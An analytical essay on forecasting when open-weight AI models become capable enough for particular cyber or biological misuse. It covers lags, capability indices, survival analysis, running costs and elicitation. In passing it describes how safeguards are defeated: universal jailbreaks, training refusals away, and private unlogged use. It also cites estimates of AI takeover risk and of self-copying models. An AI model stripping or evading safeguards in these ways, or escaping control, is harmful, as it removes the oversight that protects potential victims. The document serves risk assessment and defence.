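# Forecasting when trailing and open-weight AI models become capable enough for a given misuse

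## What is being forecast, and why it differs from catching up

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The best closed models have stayed slightly ahead of the best open-weight ones. *Open-weight models*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at about four months on a general measure of capability in May 2026, and at six to seven months in cyber capability in October 2026.

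A model can be good enough to help someone break into a company's network or make a pathogen even when several better models exist. For misuse, it is therefore usually less useful to forecast when trailing models will close the gap with the best models than when they will become good enough for the job.

Parity is the point at which an open-weight model scores as high as the best closed model of the same date. The score needed for parity keeps rising because closed models keep improving. Sufficiency is the point at which a model reaches a harm threshold, which is the fixed level of capability that suffices for a stated misuse by a stated kind of actor. The crossing date for a class of models is the date on which the first model in that class reaches the threshold. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a given level and the first open-weight model reaching it. The frontier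 is the best score any model has reached on a given measure by a given date.

Trailing models can become capable enough for a given misuse without catching up to the leading models. In an invented example, both classes of model gain 10 points every six months on an arbitrary scale, and the harm threshold is 140.

| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Harm threshold | At or above the threshold |
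|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 140 | neither |
| 6 | 130 | 110 | 20 | 140 | neither |
| 12 | 140 | 120 | 20 | 140 | closed |
| 18 | 150 | 130 | 20 | 140 | closed |
| 24 | 160 | 140 | 20 | 140 | closed and open-weight |

The open-weight models trail by 20 points at both the start and the end of these two years, so they end no closer to parity. But at month 24 they cross the threshold, and from then on anyone with the hardware to run one has a model capable enough for the misuse.

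Now let the closed models gain 15 points every six months instead of 10. The gap doubles to 40 points by month 24. The lag at the threshold grows from 12 months to 16, because closed models now get there at month 8. The open-weight crossing date does not move at all. Someone who watched only the gap would report that open-weight models were falling behind, and would be right, and month 24 would arrive all the same. (Parity can also come first. If closed models stalled at 130, open-weight models would draw level at month 18, with neither class able to do the harm.)

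That stall assumes the followers keep their pace when the leader stops, which overestimates how fast they would catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in frontier AI, distinguishes the capability gap, the calendar lag, and catch-up time, which is how long a leader could halt and still be ahead. In its illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. About 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's methods spreading to it, and that source runs out as the gap closes. So a lag measured while both were advancing is not the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

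Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave a general reason to expect trailing developers to reach fixed levels of capability while the leaders stay ahead. Better chips and algorithms make any given performance cheaper to reach, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also buy more performance for a given budget (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders stay ahead unless performance hits a ceiling. With open weights, once one developer can afford the training and publishes the model, everyone else can use it without paying to train their own.

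A real case from July 2026 resembles the invented table. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test models, examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the frontier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a model far from parity cleared a fixed bar once. That bar is not a harm threshold, since the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Whether a model has already crossed also depends on the bar chosen. On a harder one, exploits that let an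 attacker run any code on the target, Kimi K3 managed 0 out of 41, against an average of 20 for the strongest models.

The gap still matters for defence. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capability is available without safeguards. If they use that time well, the capability attackers need, shown as a flat line in the table, will start to rise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) allows for this, since the same capability can be above or below a risk threshold depending on how resilient the receiving society is at the time. A flat line probably suits biology better than cyber. Pilz and colleagues say biotechnology may favour offence so heavily that even superior models do little for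 the defender.

The size of the capability gap does not measure the danger. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which presents a welfare model of open-weight release, points out that a release can narrow the difference between privileged and constrained actors while increasing what all of them can do, including attackers.

Closed models usually cross a threshold first, but the open-weight crossing needs a separate forecast because release takes away the developer's means of control. Nobody can monitor private copies or recall the weights, and users can train a model's refusals away. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

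### What a harm threshold has to specify

AI companies already use related thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability thresholds as predefined model capabilities at which developers or regulators deem extra safety measures necessary. Risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared, as the paper acknowledges, but capability is easier to evaluate.

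To reach OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, a model must give novices meaningful counterfactual uplift that allows them to create known biological threats, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) words it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the internet alone. The threshold specifies an actor (novices), a misuse (creating known threats, as opposed to new ones) and a comparison (the internet alone). Changing any of these changes how capable a model must be to reach the threshold. A model that helps a novice a good deal may not help a trained virologist, who might need a much stronger model to benefit. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise asks evaluators to state the harmful outcome and the threshold, and to measure what a model adds to the tools an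 actor already has.

Judging whether a model is capable enough for a given misuse requires a fixed baseline. Policy debates often focus instead on marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. A model slightly better than last month's open-weight release adds little marginal risk, and the same is true of the next model when it is compared with that one. A series of such releases can take open-weight models past a fixed threshold without any single release looking decisive, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments can compound into a substantial rise in total risk.

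Evaluators cannot test the harm itself, so they use proxy benchmarks, whose scores stand in for the real capability a misuse needs. These scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, further training and computing that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. UK AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through further training, and would count a threshold as crossed at a lower as-released level than for a closed model. This is partly because ordinary users can benefit from experts' work, since one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for others to download. Forecasts based on as-released scores will therefore tend to predict threshold crossings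 too late.

### How a capability index works

To forecast when a model will reach a capability threshold, a forecaster needs a scale that can measure both the threshold and models from different years. Single benchmarks make poor scales because no model can score above 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses how the gap between leading and trailing models on a bounded measure shrinks in the long run, because both approach the same ceiling and the leader does so sooner. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those results alone would suggest that the two models are nearly equal, but on a test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

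A capability index gets around this by computing one score from many benchmarks. The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. CAISI treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model's chance p of succeeding at a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θᵢ, and the task's difficulty, δⱼ. The chance is 50% when the two are equal. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. A fitting program finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the table of results.

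CAISI reports model ability on a scale where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In the earlier DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time (14 to 1). If V4 Pro solves a harder task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

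At a 10% success rate on the harder task, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success, if the tries are independent and failures have no consequences. On CAISI's scale, the threshold for a misuse that needs only a 10% success rate is about 380 points lower than for one that needs 50%, a difference that covers most of the gap between the two models. A threshold should therefore specify the required success rate.

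Epoch AI's index adds a slope for each benchmark, which sets how fast scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks. As a model goes from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on the steep one. The same gap in ability can therefore look small or large, depending on the benchmark. *Position* (2025) points out that, because of slopes, two models with equal accuracy can also receive different ability estimates if they fail on different questions.

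The score values are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the group set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and a model's score can shift when new data come in, even if nobody has retested it. If a harm threshold were set at 150, the level of capability it represents would therefore drift with each refit. Tying the threshold to a named model or to a success rate on stated tasks is safer.

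A deeper worry is that a single number can hide uneven abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach behind Epoch's index using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it cannot cleanly capture what a model can do. Several Claude models scored higher than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images. This matters for misuse because a model with a middling index may be unusually skilled in the one relevant domain. On CAISI's separate index for cyber, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model two months newer than the one it matched overall. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, add that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing, for which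 psychologists designed these methods.

### The three unknowns

With models and threshold on one scale, the forecast is a short sum. Write h for the harm threshold:

open-weight crossing date at h = closed crossing date at h + lag at h

This is true by the definition of lag, so all the difficulty is in the three inputs: where the threshold lies, when closed models reach it, and how long open-weight models take to follow. If a closed model has already crossed the threshold, that date is known; otherwise it must be forecast too. The lag is written with an h because it may differ between levels. *How far behind are open models?* measures the lag separately for each score, dating each measurement from the day an open model first passed a score that a closed model had already passed.

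The threshold h is usually the least certain of the three, and the pace of progress determines how far an error in h shifts the forecast date. In the invented table, open-weight models gain 10 points in six months, so a forecaster who sets h 20 points too high will forecast a date a year too late, an error as long as the entire lag.

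## Two ways to date the crossing: add a lag, or measure against a fixed threshold

A forecaster can date the open-weight crossing by adding a lag to the date when closed models crossed. Alternatively, they can decide what score a misuse requires and test each open-weight release against it, which needs no data on closed models. The two methods use different evidence and can give dates many months apart.

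### Adding a lag

UK AISI adds a lag when it treats the gap between open and closed models as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic acted on the same reasoning in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to follow, so it gave trusted defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) declared the head start over. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could also build such exploits on its own.

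As a procedure, the method has three steps:

1. Find the first closed model that showed the capability, and note its release date, C.
2. Collect earlier cases in which an open-weight model matched a closed one, and take the typical lag, L.
3. Forecast the open-weight crossing at C + L, with a range taken from the spread of past lags.

Adding a lag doesn't require placing the harm threshold on any scale, because the forecaster only has to identify a model and what it did. There is also a causal reason to expect lags to repeat, since trailing developers learn from leading ones. Some do so by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says Chinese developers use distillation to replicate American models' capabilities at a fraction of the cost. If followers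 progress mainly by copying, a faster leader gives them more to copy, and a forecast pegged to the leader moves in the right direction.

This method worked well in the Mythos case. UK AISI had estimated the lag in cyber at 4 to 7 months. Adding that to April 2026 gives August to November, and GLM-5.3 was out by 17 September, when CAISI published an assessment of it. But UK AISI had warned that its measurements did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. The match is also somewhat loose. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, and the claim that Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can both build exploits autonomously does not mean that they are equally good at it.

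### Measuring against a fixed threshold

Despite that account of copying, Remler wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail. Remler says policy based on rankings "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap ...".

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, applies this to attackers, in effect putting the threshold at about the level of Claude Opus 4.5. On that view, it hardly matters how much better Mythos is. Attackers could already get help from closed models through fake accounts and creative prompting, but the provider logged everything, so a later investigation could expose their methods and targets. Saxe thinks this deterred many of them. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was the first open-weight model widely regarded as able to carry out long tasks on its own, an ability that had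 taken off among closed models with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and attackers could run it in private.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". He was talking mostly about safeguards. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. A person planning an attack would therefore get more out of GLM-5.2, although Opus 4.7 is more capable.

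This is awkward for anyone adding a lag, because C is the date on which a capability first existed, and attackers may have had no access to it then. (They may also have had some. The Next Web notes that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request, in closed models from xAI and Google. A closed developer can at least patch those.)

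The fixed-threshold procedure runs as follows:

1. Write down the misuse, the actor, and the success rate that the actor needs.
2. Turn these into a score, h, on a test that open-weight models can take.
3. Test each new open-weight model, with serious elicitation. The crossing date is the release date of the first one to score h or more.
4. If none has done so, extend the trend. If the best open-weight model scored s₀ at date t₀, and open-weight models gain g points a month, then

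open-weight crossing date at h = t₀ + (h − s₀) / g

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Suppose an attack has six equally hard steps, the model gets one try at each, and the attacker needs the whole attack to succeed half the time. If the steps are independent, the model must succeed at each with probability 0.5^(1/6), or about 89%. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, this requires an ability about 365 points above the difficulty of a single step. If the attacker is an expert who can do three of the steps unaided, the model has to do only the other three, with about a 79% chance of success at each. That lowers the threshold for the same attack by 130 points, to about 235 above the difficulty of a single step.

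Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* draws roughly this distinction. Attackers cannot simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, but skilled vulnerability researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models that are well short of the best. A single "cyber threshold" could not be accurate for both groups.

SaferAI's own researchers doubt that a capability score is the right place to stop. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that a developer who only checks whether a model has passed a capability threshold never measures the risk, and so cannot say how much a safeguard reduces it. They estimate expected yearly damage instead, from four factors:

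expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented case, 50 groups make four attempts a year each, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Suppose a model raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts to six, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $2.5 million. Expected damage more than triples, to $72 million a year, although no single factor has doubled. A regulator who had set a limit of $60 million a year could then tie the threshold to harm by defining h as the lowest benchmark score at which expected damage passes that limit.

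The difficulty is estimating how each factor changes with a model's score. For one of nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts make estimates, discuss them and estimate again. For the other eight, they tried using language models in the role of experts, but the models' estimates of added risk tended to be lower than the humans'. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time already raised the estimated risk. The experts' estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, which is a problem because a threshold that no model has reached yet will usually lie among the hard tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

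### Both methods on one example

Suppose that closed and open-weight developers each release a model every four months and gain 8 points per release on another invented scale, and that today is month 13.

| Score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | month 0 | month 8 | 8 months |
| 128 | month 4 | month 12 | 8 months |
| 136 | month 8 | none yet | at least 5 months |
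| 144 | month 12 | none yet | at least 1 month |

The misuse requires a score of 140. The first closed model to reach that was released in month 12 and scored 144, so adding the 8-month lag gives month 20.

Under the fixed-threshold method, the best open-weight model scores 128, which is 12 points below the threshold of 140. At 2 points a month, the trend line reaches 140 in month 18, but no model is released that month. The month-16 model should score 136 and the month-20 model 144, so the crossing again comes in month 20. The methods agree because the lag is stable and a closed model has already crossed the threshold.

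For a second misuse, the threshold is 160, which no closed model has reached, so someone adding a lag must also forecast C. If closed models keep their pace, they reach 160 in month 20, and the lag method puts the open-weight crossing at month 28, the same month the open-weight trend gives. If a closed model instead jumps to 160 in month 16, the lag method gives month 24, while the trend still gives month 28 because no open-weight model has changed. Which forecast is better then depends on whether followers can copy whatever produced the jump. A training method that leaks or that others can reconstruct favours the earlier date. If the jump came from a huge amount of computing that followers cannot afford, it should do little to speed them up.

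The same dependence makes it hard to put an error range on C + L. If followers progress independently, an earlier closed crossing means a longer lag, so the errors in C and L cancel. If followers copy, the lag stays the same and any error in C carries over into the forecast. It is therefore a mistake to treat the two errors as unrelated without first considering how the followers progress.

**The lag is changing.** If the threshold is again 140 and open-weight developers gain 3 points a month from month 12 on, their month-16 release scores 140 and crosses it. Forecasters who added the old lag or extended the old trend would both have predicted the crossing four months too late. Extending the trend still has some advantage, because the faster pace may show up in partial results or smaller releases before open-weight models reach a new level and the lag there can be measured.

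Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) contains figures that show how fast a lag could change. They concern the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's fit to data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, puts the lag at about 4.4 months. It also has the task length doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Each further doubling therefore takes the open-weight models 1.6 months less, and after n doublings

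lag = 4.4 − 1.6n months

If the 4.4-month lag applies to 12-hour tasks, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 can do, then the lag is 2.8 months for 24-hour tasks and 1.2 months for 48-hour tasks, and open-weight models would reach 96-hour tasks first. That is hard to believe if followers depend on leaders for much of their progress, so the two doubling times probably cannot both continue. But adding 4.4 months to every future crossing by a closed model assumes a constant lag, which contradicts Mozilla's own fit.

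**The threshold lies between two releases.** In the example, the closed model from month 8 scored 136 and the next one, from month 12, scored 144, on either side of the threshold of 140. Suppose an open-weight developer releases a model ahead of schedule in month 18, and it scores 141. Anyone can then download a model sufficient for the misuse, but someone waiting for an open-weight match to the month-12 model would still be waiting.

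Elicitation can have a similar effect. If skilled users can get 4 more points out of an open-weight model than the testers did, the month-16 release, which scored 136, already reaches the threshold.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model that reasons at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the open-weight R1, which matched several of its benchmark scores. The lag was 4.3 months, but it is less clear whether to date that lag to September or to January.

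The lag can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is how long ago closed models first reached the level of a new open-weight model. For January's open-weight model, it was 4.3 months. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to reach the level of a new closed model. For September's closed model, it was also 4.3 months, but nobody could know that until January.

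When a closed model has just done something worrying, a forecaster needs the forward-looking lag, which is how long trailing models will take to match it. Only the backward-looking lag is available, so the add-a-lag method uses that instead. This is harmless when lags are stable, but it underestimates the wait when lags are growing. Suppose each new level in the invented table takes longer to match, so that 136 takes 10 months and 144 takes 12. In month 13, the latest backward-looking lag is still 8 months, which is 4 months shorter than the wait that has just begun.

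The backward-looking version is better for charting how lags have changed. A forward-looking chart places each lag at the date of the closed model. A closed model released three months ago appears on it only if an open-weight model has already matched it, so every recent point is a short lag. The line would fall towards the present even if lags had not changed. Placing each lag at the date of the open-weight model avoids this, but the latest value is still not a forecast.

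### Counting the lags that have not ended

In the invented table, 136 and 144 have no completed lag yet. Leaving them out biases a forward forecast towards early dates, because long lags are more likely than short ones to be unfinished when someone counts them.

Suppose closed models have passed eight levels on some benchmark. Open-weight models matched four of them after 4, 5, 6 and 8 months. They have not yet matched the other four, which closed models passed 2, 7, 9 and 10 months ago. The median of the finished lags is 5.5 months, but three of the unfinished lags are already longer.

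Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for this problem. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends with some patients still alive, because it takes into account that each of those patients has lived at least that long. The usual tool, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, works through the durations at which cases ended. At each one, it multiplies the surviving share by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of cases that had lasted that long and d is the number that ended then. Here, a level "survives" until an open-weight model matches it.

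| Months since the closed crossing | Levels followed that long and still unmatched | Matched at this point | Estimated share still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 71% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 57% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 38% |

The level that has been waiting only 2 months drops out before the first row because it has not yet reached month 4. The one at 7 months counts in the first three rows and then drops out. The estimated share falls below half at 8 months, so the median lag is 8 months, not 5.5.

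The estimate also helps once a wait is under way. If a closed model crossed a harm threshold seven months ago and no open-weight model has followed, adding the 5.5-month median lag gives a date that has already passed. In the table, about a third of the levels still unmatched after seven months are matched by the eighth. The estimate is little help beyond eight months, where 38% of the probability lies, because no lag longer than that has ended.

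The arithmetic assumes that the lags still running resemble the finished ones, which may not hold. A level that a closed model reached by an unusual jump may be harder to copy than the levels before it. When one open-weight model matches several levels on the same day, as R1 did, the lags it ends are not independent observations. A lag can also appear to be running only because nobody tested the open-weight model that ended it, in which case the correction gives too late a date. Being first past a given score also depends partly on luck, so if testers run more closed models than open-weight ones, the closed models get more chances at a lucky early result and the lags look longer than they are.

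None of this affects a forecaster who has a threshold score and a good series of open-weight test results. The correction is most useful when the only evidence about a capability is that a closed model has it, which is common with newly demonstrated capabilities.

### What follows from crossing a biological threshold

How much effort to put into dating a crossing precisely depends on how much harm the crossing would do. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate that harm for biology. His threshold was a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use biological weapons. This is close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that one. Greenblatt compared a world with open-weight models above his threshold to one with only well-guarded closed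 models above it. His argument does not depend on how far open-weight models trail.

Greenblatt guessed that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people. At that death toll, 100,000 deaths a year corresponds to one extra pandemic every 300 years. The guess depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, and on whether early incidents would inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings.

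At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that having the weights, rather than using the same model through a company's service, would add that much ordinary economic benefit, so release is harmful on these grounds alone.

But he expected most deaths from AI to come later, from much more powerful systems escaping human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain models and study their internals, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. If this lowers the risk of takeover even slightly, it could save more lives than bioterrorism would take. At 100,000 deaths a year for five years, bioterrorism would kill 500,000 people, so release would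 break even if it reduced the 1.6 billion expected deaths by about 0.03%.

With these stakes, almost any effect on takeover risk is big enough to decide the question, so the direction of the effect matters most. Greenblatt thought open weights probably reduced the risk but did not try to show this in full, and he acknowledged that they could also speed up the development of dangerous systems. He would not campaign for releasing models above the threshold, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he thought that people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against it either. He did want developers who release such models to leave virology out of the training data and to support screening of DNA orders.

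Greenblatt's view changes at a second, higher threshold, where a model can speed up AI research considerably (perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast) or can survive and copy itself without human help. Above that threshold, he thought release would probably be bad on balance. Applying his argument therefore requires dating both crossings. By his estimate, each year between them would bring about 100,000 deaths in expectation. Noticing the first crossing a year late would lead to roughly as many, if earlier notice would have prevented the release.

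One objection was that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models. They mostly worked with small ones, including an 8-billion-parameter version of R1, far smaller than the original. Greenblatt expected researchers to move to larger models over time. But if the objection is right, small models alone could provide most of the research benefit, and they will reach the biological threshold later than large ones.

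## The objection that downloadable weights are not yet usable capability

Both methods forecast the day when a capable enough model becomes available to download. In April 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that most attackers would gain the capability later than that. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, and people were warning that an open-weight equivalent would arrive before the world's software was ready for it. In the Interconnects post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert replied that a dangerous system consists of the weights, which are all a download supplies, plus a harness (software that gives the model tools and lets it act) and the computing power to run it all.

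Lambert estimated that leading closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 have 3 to 5 trillion parameters, and the largest open-weight models about 1 trillion. Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus, and he guessed that this was partly because Mythos was about twice the size. He estimated that running an 8-trillion-parameter model would take something like 100 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and cost about $10,000 a day, and that it might still be slow. He asked readers not to take these figures as ground truth, but the number of chips is reasonable. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 8,000 gigabytes, which would fill 100 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

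On this view, an open-weight Mythos would give the best attackers better tools, but it "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". This objection concerns who can use the capability, and a harm threshold already specifies an actor. It hardly changes the date when an intelligence service would cross the threshold, but for a lone criminal, a forecaster has to add the time until they can afford to run the model and have a working harness.

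The weak point is the assumption that a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview must also be as large. Lambert himself was unsure how much expert knowledge had gone into training Mythos Preview. He guessed that most of its hacking skill came from strong coding ability, which developers can teach with public code, so he expected open-weight models to stay closer to the frontier there than in general ability. GLM-5.3 fits that guess. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai set out to build a better coding agent and rewarded it for finding security flaws. The model also more than doubled its predecessor's score at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not intended.

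In a post quoted by traeai, Lambert called GLM-5.3 "another step towards the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities". In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he accepted its benchmark scores as "the real deal" but thought the model was probably narrower than its closed rivals. That narrowness does not protect against a misuse that needs only the skills the model has.

### What it costs to run an attack

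UK AISI reports that a run of its simulated 32-step network attack using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the actual costs may have differed.

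These sums are so far below $10,000 a day partly because a host shares its hardware among many customers, who each pay only for the tokens they use, whereas Lambert was pricing a private copy. A host can keep logs, so an attacker who uses one gives up some of the privacy that Saxe thinks makes open-weight models attractive. An attacker who insists on privacy and wants a very large model would pay something closer to Lambert's price.

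But a model that is cheap to run can still be expensive per success if it often fails. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never a frontier model in cyber. The average cost of a success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. If a $46 run succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $460 on average. If an $85 run succeeds six times in ten, each success costs about $142, so the model with the more expensive runs is the better buy.

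UK AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Almost any attacker can afford these amounts, so at these prices the obstacle is whether the model can do the job.

The cost of the harness is harder to estimate, but researchers at Epoch AI provided one indication in October 2026. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack six new Firefox releases, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. All six attacks succeeded, at about $1,000 of computing each. Total spending was more than $100,000, including preliminary testing and work on a realistic offline environment.

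Lambert was right that weights alone are not enough for an attack, but most of that cost is paid only once. The total averages about $17,000 per release over six releases, while someone who received the finished setup would pay about $1,000. No host, including Z.ai, refused the work, although the researchers described it as a security exercise. Spending a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser produced no working attack, so money does not always make up for a model's lack of capability.

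Running a model on a home computer is private and relatively inexpensive. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG AI Research released EXAONE 4.0 32B in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1, and it came within two points of o1 on three general measures. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the practical delay may be somewhat longer. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's running record listed no newer measurement for consumer hardware. The 2025 result also relies on general tests, which are very different from a 32-step attack.

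The small models on Epoch AI's list have at most 33 billion parameters, under 1% of Lambert's figure of 8 trillion. Capability reached home computers because newer small models got better. The cost of running a copy of Mythos Preview is therefore a poor guide to when its abilities will be cheap.

Rented models get cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Suppose that running a sufficient model costs P when it first appears, that an actor can pay B, and that the price falls by a factor of k each year. The actor then has to wait

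access delay = log(P/B) / log(k) years

Starting from Lambert's $10,000 a day, that gives:

| What the actor can pay per day | Wait if prices fall fivefold a year | Wait if prices fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | none | none |
| $1,000 | 17 months | 12 months |
| $100 | 34 months | 24 months |

These waits are rough estimates because the starting price is a guess and the rates come from ordinary benchmarks. There may be no wait left for some misuse. Tom Uren of Risky Biz thinks that straightforward hacking no longer needs a frontier model and that a hacker could get enough help from Qwen 3.6, which runs locally.

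### Why test scores can be too low

Access costs delay the date when a model becomes capable enough for a given misuse, but elicitation brings that date closer because a determined user can often get more out of a model than the testers did.

UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models. Evaluators who want to keep their test questions private may use third-party hosts that promise not to store data, and *How far behind are open models?* warns that degraded service from these hosts may make open-weight models look further behind than they are. With Kimi K3, the hosting arrangements limited UK AISI and CAISI to a selection of their cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks, which makes the estimate less certain, though not necessarily too low.

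An attacker with enough money can also keep training the model. OpenAI simulated this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 by training one of them to be as capable as possible at biology and cyber tasks. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss scored only slightly below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models on one biology test.

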